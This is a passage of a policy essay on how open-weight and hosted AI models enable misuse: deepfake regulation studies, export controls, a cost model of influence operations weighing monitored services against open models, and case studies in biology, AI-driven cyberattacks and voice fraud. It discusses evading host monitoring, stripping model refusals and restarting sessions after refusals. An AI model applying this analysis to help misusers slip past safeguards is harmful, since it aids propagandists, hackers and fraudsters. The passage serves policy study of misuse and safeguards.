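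Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for such an effect on 4chan and two other websites, which they called A and B. They counted posts each week from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the closure and the law, they used a method called synthetic control, which predicts activity in a site's deepfake section from its other pornographic sections. For each week the prediction is

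*w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*y*ₖ,

where each *y* is the number of posts in one of the other sections and the *w*s are fixed shares that add up to 1. The researchers chose the shares that best reproduced the deepfake section's activity before 28 April 2025, when the House voted. They attributed any later gap between the prediction and the real count to the two events.

To judge whether a gap was unusual, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, treating each as if it had been the one affected. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the prediction became after the vote.

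| Site and section | Average gap in posts per week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Activity grew in the three sections with the clearest results. Website A also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than predicted. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues later studied, 86% of 1,000 sampled opening posts were requests for sexual deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law mostly moved the activity elsewhere. Similarly, MrDeepFakes itself had opened a week after Reddit closed its deepfakes forum.

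The study gives good reason to doubt that activity fell on these sites, but is less convincing about why activity rose. The increase on Website A began in mid-March, before either event, perhaps because new duties under the UK's Online Safety Act were about to apply. An outage took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, which makes the comparison there harder to interpret. Any one of ten sections also has a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck.

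A more serious problem is that AI image and video tools were improving throughout the period. That would have increased posting in the deepfake sections much more than in the others, even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. The researchers also did not follow users from one site to another, so they can't say how many of the new contributors came from MrDeepFakes. The study ended months before the law's removal duties took effect in May 2026, so it tested whether the prospect of enforcement discouraged people, not the effect of enforcement itself.

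### Where legal duties apply

Ding and colleagues reviewed the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act and 63 laws from 44 states on AI-generated intimate images. Most of the state laws punish individuals who make, request or share the images, so they mainly increase *R*, the misuser's expected loss from getting caught. Only five of the state laws (8%) explicitly apply to companies or people who provide the technology. The table shows four of these five, along with the federal law and a Minnesota law passed in May 2026.

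| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal) | Platforms that carry users' posts | Removing reported images within 48 hours |
| California | Social media platforms | Giving users an accessible way to report images |
| New York | Websites | Permanently removing images on a court's order |
| Tennessee | People who make, possess or distribute certain software | Bans tools designed to create the prohibited material |
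| Arkansas | Providers and developers of image generators | Allows the state to sue if reasonable safeguards were missing |
| Minnesota | Owners of websites, apps and other services | Bans letting users nudify images with them |

The federal, California and New York laws cover images that already exist. Minnesota's law goes further and would cover a typical nudification service, but Ding and colleagues note that it does not cover the underlying models. Tennessee's wording could apply to someone who publishes a model fine-tuned for abuse, though probably not to the developer of a general model that others adapted. Arkansas's law depends on how people have used the technology, so it might apply to that developer. A court would then have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard in weights that anyone can alter.

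Reuters reported that the federal law could cover images of full nudity or explicit sex acts, which suggests that it might not cover many of Grok's bikini pictures. A lawyer told Reuters that in the UK, users who create non-consensual sexualised images can face prosecution, and a company like xAI could face significant fines under the Online Safety Act if it failed to police its tools adequately. The European Commission opened its own investigation into X on 26 January 2026. In all these cases, the authorities have an identifiable company to investigate.

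Export controls have followed the same pattern. An earlier US rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations but exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Tech Policy Press attributes the exemption to the practical impossibility of containing weights once they are published. The government does not currently enforce the rule. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was instead a letter telling the company that it needed a licence. It was the first US export control on an AI model in use, and it applied to two models that Anthropic could switch off. Harvard Law Review points out that it is still unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a prompt from a foreigner.

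Writers disagree about whether export controls could work for open weights. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) warns that such controls have historically worked far less well for software and data than for physical goods. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control on publication but argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Requiring a licence to publish would raise a constitutional question in the US. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

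A US licence would also not cover many of the most important models, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

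## A cost model: monitored service against open model

A misuser banned by a host loses only what it costs to regain access or to work without the host. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates both costs for influence operations, covert campaigns in which governments or hired firms spread political messages through false accounts and websites. Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared three ways of producing short social media posts: paying people to write them, using a language model on a monitored service, and running an open-weight model privately.

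### The cost of a post

Suppose a propaganda office already has its false accounts and needs *n* posts. It pays its staff *w* dollars an hour and each of them writes *L* posts an hour, so a post costs *w*/*L* and the campaign costs

manual cost = *n* × *w*/*L*.

With a language model, the staff write prompts and check the results. They process outputs *α* times as fast as they could write posts themselves, so the labour for one output costs *w*/(*αL*). Running the model adds an inference cost, *IC*. Only a share *p* of the outputs is good enough to post, perhaps after a light edit, so the office pays for 1/*p* outputs per post, or two if half are usable.

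A host may also notice what the office is doing. Musser assumes that every output carries the same chance *λ* of detection, and that each detection costs the office a penalty *P*, mostly the staff time needed to open a new account. On average this adds *Pλ* to the cost of an output. If *p*₁ is the usable share on the service,

monitored service = (*n*/*p*₁) × (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC* + *Pλ*).

An office that runs its own copy of an open model, with usable share *p*₂, has no host to ban it. It pays a fixed cost *FC* instead, for instance to fine-tune the model:

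open model = (*n*/*p*₂) × (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) + *FC*.

*FC* is the fixed cost *F* defined earlier for any misuser. *Pλ* is a version of *R*, the expected loss from getting caught, but it grows with every output.

| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| *L* | Posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| *α* | Speed of reviewing compared with writing | 2 to 10 | 6 |
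| *IC* | Cost of running the model for one output | $0.0006 to $0.024 | About $0.01 |
| *P* | Cost of each detection | Half an hour to two hours of wages | $6.84 |
| *p*, *λ*, *FC*, *n* | Usable share, detection rate, fixed cost, number of posts | Chosen for each case | |

The wages and writing speeds come from job advertisements and news reports about Russian propaganda. Cyber Front Z, an organization in St Petersburg, expected 200 comments a shift, while the Internet Research Agency had wanted only five or six tweets an hour from the people who ran its Twitter accounts. Nobody had measured how quickly propagandists review a language model's output, so Musser borrowed the range for *α* from studies of programmers who use code-completion tools.

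### Where the open model becomes cheaper

At the midpoints, a post written by hand costs about 36 cents, while an output from a language model costs 6 cents to review and 1 cent to generate. This example assumes that 85% of outputs are usable whichever model the office chooses, that the service detects misuse once in every 1,000 outputs (*λ* = 0.1%), and that fine-tuning the open model costs $600. A usable post then costs 9.1 cents on the service and 8.3 cents on the open model, not counting the $600 for fine-tuning.

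The service costs more per post by *Pλ*/*p*, or 0.8 cents. The office recovers its $600 after

*n* = *p* × *FC*/(*Pλ*) = 0.85 × 600/(6.84 × 0.001) ≈ 75,000 posts.

Eighty-eight bans cost $600. At one ban per 1,000 outputs, the office receives that many after 88,000 outputs, about 75,000 of which are usable.

| Usable posts | By hand | Monitored service | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $365 | $91 | $683 |
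| 10,000 | $3,650 | $913 | $1,430 |
| 100,000 | $36,500 | $9,130 | $8,930 |
| 10 million | $3.65 million | $913,000 | $833,000 |

Small users therefore choose the service, while large users choose the open model. An office that wants 1,000 posts can expect one or perhaps two bans and has about a 31% chance of finishing without any, so paying $600 to avoid them makes no sense. In *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, CSET's plain-language summary of the work, Musser expects some small or decentralised campaigns to use a monitored service even though they know it is monitored.

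Musser's average for this case is higher, at about 130,000. Musser draws 10,000 random sets of values from the ranges in the table, calculates the answer for each and averages the results. Because the formula divides by the penalty, low penalties raise the average more than high ones reduce it. If the penalty were equally likely to be $2 or $12, for example, the open model would pay off after 300,000 or 50,000 outputs, an average of 175,000. Using the average penalty of $7 would give only 86,000. The 130,000 also includes outputs the office throws away, so it corresponds to about 111,000 usable posts. The uncertainty is much larger than either correction, with 95% of the simulated answers falling between 38,000 and 420,000 outputs. For a nearly identical case elsewhere in the paper, Musser gives 250,000 outputs, whereas the formula gives about 145,000.

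Writing speed, reviewing speed and the cost of running the model all cancel out of this calculation, but only because the two models are equally good. Wages still count, since they determine the penalty. When the models differ in quality, the open one becomes cheaper after

*n* = *FC* / [(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC* + *Pλ*)/*p*₁ − (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*)/*p*₂]

posts, and never becomes cheaper if the expression in square brackets is zero or negative. Suppose 95% of the service's outputs are usable and the open model stays at 85%. With one detection per 1,000 outputs, the office should keep using the service however many posts it wants, because the staff time it saves by discarding fewer outputs is worth more than the bans cost. If the host detects one output in 100, the office should switch after about 9,500 posts.

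### What monitoring is worth

A language model doesn't have to be very reliable to save a propagandist money. Without monitoring, it costs less than writing by hand when *p* is greater than 1/*α* plus a small amount for running costs, a threshold that averages about 0.25. Musser estimates that a model that produces usable posts three times out of four would save about $3 million over ten million posts, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

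If the only alternative were writing by hand, a host could wipe out the saving on such a model by detecting about 4% of outputs. With a decent open model available, the office would leave the service at a much lower detection rate. When the open model is 90% as good as the hosted one and more than half the outputs of each are usable, the office switches once the host detects about 0.2% of outputs. Detection beyond that rate adds nothing to the office's costs, so even the best possible monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. If the two models are equally good, monitoring costs a well-informed office at most *FC*, which is $600 in the example.

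Musser gives a much larger figure, $740,000, for a case where the hosted model's usable share is 0.75 and the open model's is 0.70. It doesn't follow from the paper's formulas. The most that monitoring can add is the difference between the two models' costs without any bans,

*n* × (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) × (1/*p*₂ − 1/*p*₁),

which is about $70,000 at the midpoints and $96,000 averaged over Musser's ranges. The larger figure also conflicts with the $250,000 result. An open model 93% as good as its hosted rival should leave monitoring less room to impose costs than one that is 90% as good.

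The same formulas can show how much the publication of a suitable open model is worth to a propagandist. The table keeps the worked example's assumptions and varies only campaign size and monitoring quality.

| Usable posts | Detection rate | Cheapest option without an open model | Cheapest option with one | Saving from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Service, $91 | Service, $91 | Nothing |
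| 1,000 | 10% | By hand, $365 | By hand, $365 | Nothing |
| 10 million | 0.1% | Service, $913,000 | Open model, $833,000 | $80,000 |
| 10 million | 10% | By hand, $3.65 million | Open model, $833,000 | $2.8 million |

Publication helps a large campaign 35 times as much when hosts monitor well as when they monitor badly. The marginal uplift of an open model therefore depends on the hosted services it competes with, as it did for the forger choosing between Darkroom and a website. A campaign of fewer than about 2,100 posts gains nothing from publication in either case, because the $600 is more than the office could save by not writing the posts itself.

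Without published weights, an office that wanted a private model would have to train one. Musser's figure for this is $4.6 million, an estimate of what it cost to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Even if every output of the new model were usable, training it would cost less than using the $600 open model only for campaigns of more than about 410 million outputs. The Chinese government fabricates an estimated 448 million comments a year, but Musser points out that scattered officials write many of them, and none of these officials would gain from paying to train a model. So publication matters a great deal to states too, even though some could afford to train their own models.

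### Newer models and lower prices

Musser's prices date from mid-2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model. Models of that quality have since become much cheaper to run, but this barely changes the results. If *IC* fell to zero, a post would cost 8.0 cents on the service instead of 9.1, and the open model would still pay off after 75,000 posts.

Improvements in open models matter more. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and writing a short political comment doesn't require the best model. In an experiment with GPT-3 that Musser cites, 16 of 18 generated propaganda articles made the point the researchers wanted. A 2026 open model should do at least as well, so the assumption of equal quality is more realistic now than in 2023, when Musser thought hosted models had an advantage on many tasks.

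The open model may even work better for this purpose, because hosted models refuse some requests. If refusals cut the service's usable share from 85% to 60%, the open model would become cheaper after about 13,000 posts rather than 75,000. The $600 fixed cost comes from a 2023 project in which Stanford researchers fine-tuned an open model to roughly the level of GPT-3.5. That cost has probably fallen, because people now share variants that need no further training to remove their refusals. If an office could get one running for $100, the open model would pay off after about 12,000 posts, even with the service's usable share at 85%.

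Improvements in language models also reduce the need for human review, which accounts for most of the cost in Musser's calculation. If a program could discard the unusable outputs, each output would cost only the one cent for running the model. Better quality would then be worth much less, because a bad output would waste one cent instead of seven. If the open model were 90% as good as the hosted one, a large office would leave the service once the host detected one output in about 6,200, compared with one in 870 when people do the checking.

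The penalty is harder to update. At ten million posts and a detection rate of 0.1%, the office in the example would lose about 11,800 accounts, and Musser assumes that replacing the last takes no longer than replacing the first. A host that linked the accounts by payment card or behaviour could make each replacement much more expensive. If the office had to buy a new $20 subscription after every ban, the penalty would rise from $6.84 to $26.84. Stricter hosts deter small campaigns, but they also drive large ones to open models, because the open model becomes worthwhile sooner, after 19,000 posts at the higher penalty.

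### Which models influence operations use

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, is the clearest case of an influence operation running an open model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identifies two versions of Meta's Llama 3, altered to remove their restrictions, that the network was probably running on its own servers. Each had eight billion weights, small enough to run on a good consumer graphics processor. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, reportedly helped pay for the servers.

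CopyCop is large enough for this choice to make economic sense. It was publishing more than 19,000 articles a month in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. The threshold of 88,000 outputs applies to articles as well as tweets if the penalty and detection rate are the same. Articles take longer to review, but review costs cancel out when the models are equally good. CopyCop would pass the threshold in less than five months. The network also seems to spend little on review. One article about Ukraine ended with the language model's remarks on how it had rewritten the text, which an editor would presumably have deleted.

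A campaign can continue after a hosted model refuses to help with it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it.

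The user's reports described a much larger effort, with 300 people in one province working on influence operations. According to the reports, teams there had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, but found posts elsewhere online that matched some of the user's other claims.

Other operations have continued to use hosted services:

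- Two campaigns from China used ChatGPT to write posts about American data centres and tariffs, as described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). A private company working for provincial governments probably ran one of them. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs). They could have used Chinese open models, and OpenAI says it can't determine why they didn't.
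- Russian accounts used ChatGPT to write posts and promote a fake "sovereignty" index, according to Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.
- An Iranian operation used it to improve articles that seven invented journalists then offered to real publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 such articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026.

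The Iranian operation fits Musser's prediction for small users. It produced fewer than seven articles a month, and at that rate avoiding bans would have taken centuries to save it $600, although it also generated batches of social media comments in unknown numbers. The Chinese campaigns are harder to judge because nobody outside them knows how many posts they planned.

These cases can't show what share of influence operations uses each kind of model. OpenAI investigates its own customers, so its reports will always feature ChatGPT, while an operation that runs an open model leaves no record with the developer. Researchers could identify CopyCop's models partly because the network left traces on public websites. A more careful operation of the same size might look like a group of human writers.

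Some operations also combine models. A Russian user who wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT asked it for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini, and the user who reported on the Chinese teams' open models polished those reports with ChatGPT. Musser's formulas assign all of a campaign's posts to one option, but an operation can write routine posts with an open model and use a service only for the occasional difficult job. So few outputs are unlikely to get it banned from the service.

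### Exposure and convenience

Musser's penalty covers the time it takes to open another account, but a host can also read what the user typed and publish it. The Chinese user's progress reports gave OpenAI the names of targets, a list of tactics and a rare hashtag, which investigators used to find the campaign's posts on several websites. If an office valued the secrecy it lost with each detection at $1,000, the open model would pay off after 510 posts. By October 2026, OpenAI had been publishing such investigations for more than two years, yet Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators were still using ChatGPT. They may care little about exposure, think it unlikely, or find the service convenient enough to take the risk.

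Musser suspected that propagandists might choose whatever is easiest to adopt, even when a fine-tuned open model would cost less. In 2018 some analysts expected Russia to release many deepfakes, but deepfakes remained a minor part of its operations for years after the technology became available. AI-generated images became common in disinformation only when easy text-to-image services appeared. In April 2023 a researcher found networks of Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which suggests that their operators had copied its output without reading it.

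The cost formulas don't account for this because they represent skill only as a sum of money. The $600 covers fine-tuning but not a person who knows how to do it, and an office that pays its writers $5.47 an hour may not employ anyone who does. If it had to hire an engineer for two weeks at $50 an hour, the fixed cost would rise to $4,600 and the open model would pay off after about 570,000 posts. An office that couldn't find an engineer would stay with the service, whatever the service's price. Bureaucracy can also keep an office from switching to the open model. Musser speculates that a department whose budget depends on the size of its staff might avoid any tool that reduces the need for writers.

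### Reaching an audience

Writing posts is only one of a propagandist's expenses, and often not the largest. Musser leaves out the cost of setting up and maintaining fake accounts, but acknowledges that it may be far greater than the cost of writing.

The evidence since then suggests that distribution matters much more than the choice of language model. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six appeared on X. The most popular got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 from an account with 827. The same user asked ChatGPT to edit plans for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an annual budget of up to $600,000. At Musser's midpoints, that would pay for about 6.5 million posts through a monitored service. The plans also included local agents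 and large public events, which language models can't provide cheaply.

Posting in bulk from obscure accounts achieves little. The Chinese user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments. Under the worked example's assumptions, generating 50,000 posts would cost about $4,600 on a service and $4,800 on an open model, so the access method would have barely changed the cost per successful post. Social media companies also impose their own penalties, whichever model wrote the text. The user said these companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days of its launch against Takaichi.

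Campaigns that got their stories into established news outlets reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Russian operation recruited people in Latin America to do research for a fake institute, apparently without telling them who was behind it. It used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for its managers, but also to forge supposedly leaked documents. OpenAI, which describes this campaign and the Iranian one in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, said they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

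Cheaper writing could still matter by letting more people afford to run a campaign. In January 2023, researchers at CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would increase the number of actors, according to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*. Musser's calculation can't test this prediction because it assumes an established office that already has accounts. A newcomer would probably start small, and a hosted service is cheaper at that scale. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

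## Biology, cyberattacks and voice fraud: where other barriers remain

A sexual deepfake can cause harm as soon as someone sees it, but most other misuse takes more than a model's output. A scammer with a cloned voice gains nothing until a victim sends money, and a description of a laboratory procedure causes no harm until someone with a laboratory carries it out.

The effect of a model then depends on how much of the whole job it can do. If a model does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast as before, the job takes

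(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of the original time. For the man forging pictures of a council candidate, nearly all the work was making pictures, so *s* was close to 1. Suppose another job takes 1,000 hours, and a model can help with only 200 of them. A model that works ten times as fast as a person leaves 820 hours, and one that answers instantly leaves 800. Neither a download nor a website can save this person more than a fifth of the work.

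Under the formula, anyone can complete every step given enough hours. This is roughly true of installing software but much less true of laboratory work.

### Biology: skills that are hard to write down

Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully put into words. A gardener who grafts apple trees can describe every cut, but a beginner who follows the description will probably bind the first few grafts too loosely and not find out until the grafts die.

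A language model saves reading time by finding and explaining published work, and it can suggest why an experiment failed. It doesn't supply a laboratory, materials or hands-on experience, and someone planning harm must also avoid making suppliers and colleagues suspicious. The most important question is whether a model that answers questions throughout the work can make up for missing skill.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either language models or only the internet. Participants attempted five tasks, and the main measure was how many completed the core set of tasks.

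Only four people (5.2%) succeeded with a language model and five (6.6%) without one, a difference well within what chance would produce. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including one where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

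So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. With groups of this size and a 6.6% success rate without models, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the success rate with models was at least about 22%. It would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. The results still make it unlikely that the models of the time could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

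The study's greatest limitation is that its models are well over a year old. Newer ones are far more capable, so the result can't be carried over to them. The result also applies only to novices. A trained biologist would waste less time on bad advice. She might also gain more from good advice, or gain nothing because she already knew it.

### What OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss measured

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make them as dangerous as it could, a process that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers let gpt-oss browse the web and used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating threats. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges,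 exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

The altered models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss might be slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but OpenAI concluded that it did not substantially extend what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

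Zhang is more concerned by the same tests, which he interprets as finding that the release could add new biological capabilities. He also points out that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best open and closed models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

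The written test measures whether a model can identify what an expert would do, so these scores can be high even though novices who had a model to help them mostly failed in the trial. The trial tested whether beginners could do the work themselves, which requires them to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice by hand. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model helps novices, though it may be better evidence that it helps people who already have some training.

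Worst-case tests also become less reliable over time when the weights are public. OpenAI measured what its own staff could get out of gpt-oss with 2025 methods, but misusers can apply later methods to the same files. Z.ai brought in outsiders by having vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before publication, though security specialists are better placed to judge cyberattacks than biology.

Even a thorough evaluation may be inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the research institute Mila, who remarked that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

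Publication probably matters more than hosting in biology, provided the model is of real help. A website's convenience makes little difference to someone who faces months of laboratory work, but the host's ability to monitor and refuse requests could do a lot to protect everyone else. A long project generates many questions. If a host has a 1% chance of noticing each dangerous question, a person who asks 300 has about a 5% chance of escaping notice (0.99³⁰⁰). Being noticed could also lead to a visit from the police rather than the loss of an account. Someone who runs the model privately avoids that risk, but could still be noticed when buying materials.

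### Cyberattacks: the model can do more of the work

In computer security, software can carry out a model's instructions without a person typing them in. A program called a harness, or agentic framework, passes the instructions to other software, returns the results to the model and repeats the process. The model can search a target's systems for weaknesses, try to exploit one and, if that fails, use the result to adjust its next attempt. Many of these frameworks began as tools for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weak points.

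On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its officials attributed the attacks' low cost and persistence to the frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An illegal reseller sells access to a hosted model without the host's permission, as the group that Microsoft sued in 2024 allegedly did.

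The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, most of which organisations could have fixed. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC adds that the tools give a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. Their advantages are speed, exhaustive searching and low running costs. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, though later frameworks may be stealthier.

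Italy's cybersecurity agency was more worried about inexperienced attackers. It described a campaign in which one AI agent assigned five others the tasks of gathering information, finding weaknesses, breaking in and maintaining access. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours. The agency judged that such software gives less experienced people a reach they rarely get from conventional hacking (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*). The two assessments are compatible if typical attackers already had the necessary skills and newcomers did not.

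An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little an attacker may need to do. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that the attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. According to Johnson, Loui said at a hacker conference in November that many attackers use older open models, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, they can often start a new session.

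The attacker still has to get the framework running, avoid detection and turn access into money or intelligence. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint described people on Russian-language forums looking for tutors, offering to work for free to learn, and asking for models without restrictions. According to Otto, Gray said the frameworks were free but criminals were still learning to operate them.

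This closely resembles the early deepfake forums, where the code was free but most people still asked for help. Gray expects the next step to be similar too, and is watching for pay-per-use services that run everything for the buyer, much as ransomware gangs already rent out their software to less skilled criminals. Such a service would spare attackers the technical work, as nudification websites did for people who could not install an image model. As of early December 2026, this was still a forecast.

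The model and the framework are published separately, and withholding one wouldn't disable the other, because a framework can work with a resold hosted model. Recalling a framework is no easier than recalling weights. In November the security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of a testing tool that attackers had abused, but independent copies remain accessible, according to The Hacker News (2026).

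Hackers have also had a good deal of help from closed models. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns* (Otto, 2026) describes a report by Anthropic on operations it had disrupted. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and in another a group of Chinese undergraduates produced software for exploiting flaws. Anthropic could intervene because it hosted the models.

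The NCSC did not say what share of the attacks used each route, so we can't tell from its finding whether publication or hosting matters more. Publication is still relevant in Gray's account, because the forum members were asking for unrestricted models as well as lessons. For now, publication seems to matter most to people with some technical skill, and a criminal hosting service would matter most to those without it.

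The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) treats the spread of these models as proliferation, the term diplomats use for the spread of weapons. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project to map how malicious actors could get AI capabilities and then examine whether existing arms-control frameworks could help. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026) examined the growing risk from malicious non-state groups and why policy has not kept pace. Arms control has traditionally relied on goods being hard to copy, so it offers no obvious way to keep a downloadable file from such groups.

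### Voice fraud: cheap voices and the rest of the scam

Voice cloning reduces the time a scammer needs to sound like a particular person. The scammer still has to find a recording of that person, choose someone who would trust the voice, invent a reason for urgency and collect the money without a bank stopping the payment.

Imitating a voice is no longer much of an obstacle to fraud. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A frightened parent on a poor phone line would presumably do no better than these volunteers, who knew they were being tested.

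Commercial services make cloned voices easy to get. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning companies in *AI Voice Cloning* (2025) and cloned a voice from publicly available audio at four. Those four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed, and relied on customers to confirm their right to use the voice. The other two made cloning harder, Descript by asking for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement and Resemble AI by requiring live audio for a customer's first clone.

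A downloadable model needs no such permission. Resemble AI checks for live audio on its hosted service, but it also published the weights of a voice-cloning model in 2025 and can't check anything when people run that model on their own computers. Microsoft released a speech model in August 2025 and disabled the public code within weeks, saying that people had used the model in ways inconsistent with its purpose, but others had already copied it.

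If most voice-cloning services accept a ticked box as proof of consent, a swindler gains little by installing a model. Suppose a gang spends three hours researching and calling each victim and pays its callers $10 an hour, so that labour costs $30 per victim. A $5 voice from a hosted service adds a sixth to that cost. A free model would save at most the $5, and somebody would have to set it up. Hosted services therefore matter more for small gangs. Stricter consent checks would make downloadable models more valuable to swindlers, just as better monitoring of text services makes open language models more valuable to propagandists.

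Using a hosted service at least leaves evidence. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The man who made the recording told NBC News it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. The voice company ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, and investigators traced the calls through the telephone companies that carried them. The telephone trail would have existed even if he had used a private copy of an open model.

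The FBI warned in May 2025 that impostors were using text messages and AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior US officials. In July, The Washington Post reported that someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. It is unclear from either account whether the voices came from a hosted service or a downloaded model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI-assisted scams as well documented but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are, so it isn't yet possible to compare hosted and downloaded models by the money lost to scams.

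### The gap between open and closed models, and who can run the largest

Voice models are small enough to run on home computers. The language models that matter most for biology and advanced cyberattacks can be hundreds of times larger, and the best ones are mostly closed. Zhang put open-weight models six months to a year behind the best closed models as of June 2026, following a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated.

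The lag varies by task, which an average doesn't show. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, published in December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests and about level with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 led in searching and browsing when it was released a month later. The estimate may also be out of date, since it predates both models.

If the lag between closed and open models still holds, an open model comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 should appear between August 2026 and February 2027. Anthropic's doubts about state weapons programmes would then apply to a model that nobody could monitor or withdraw.

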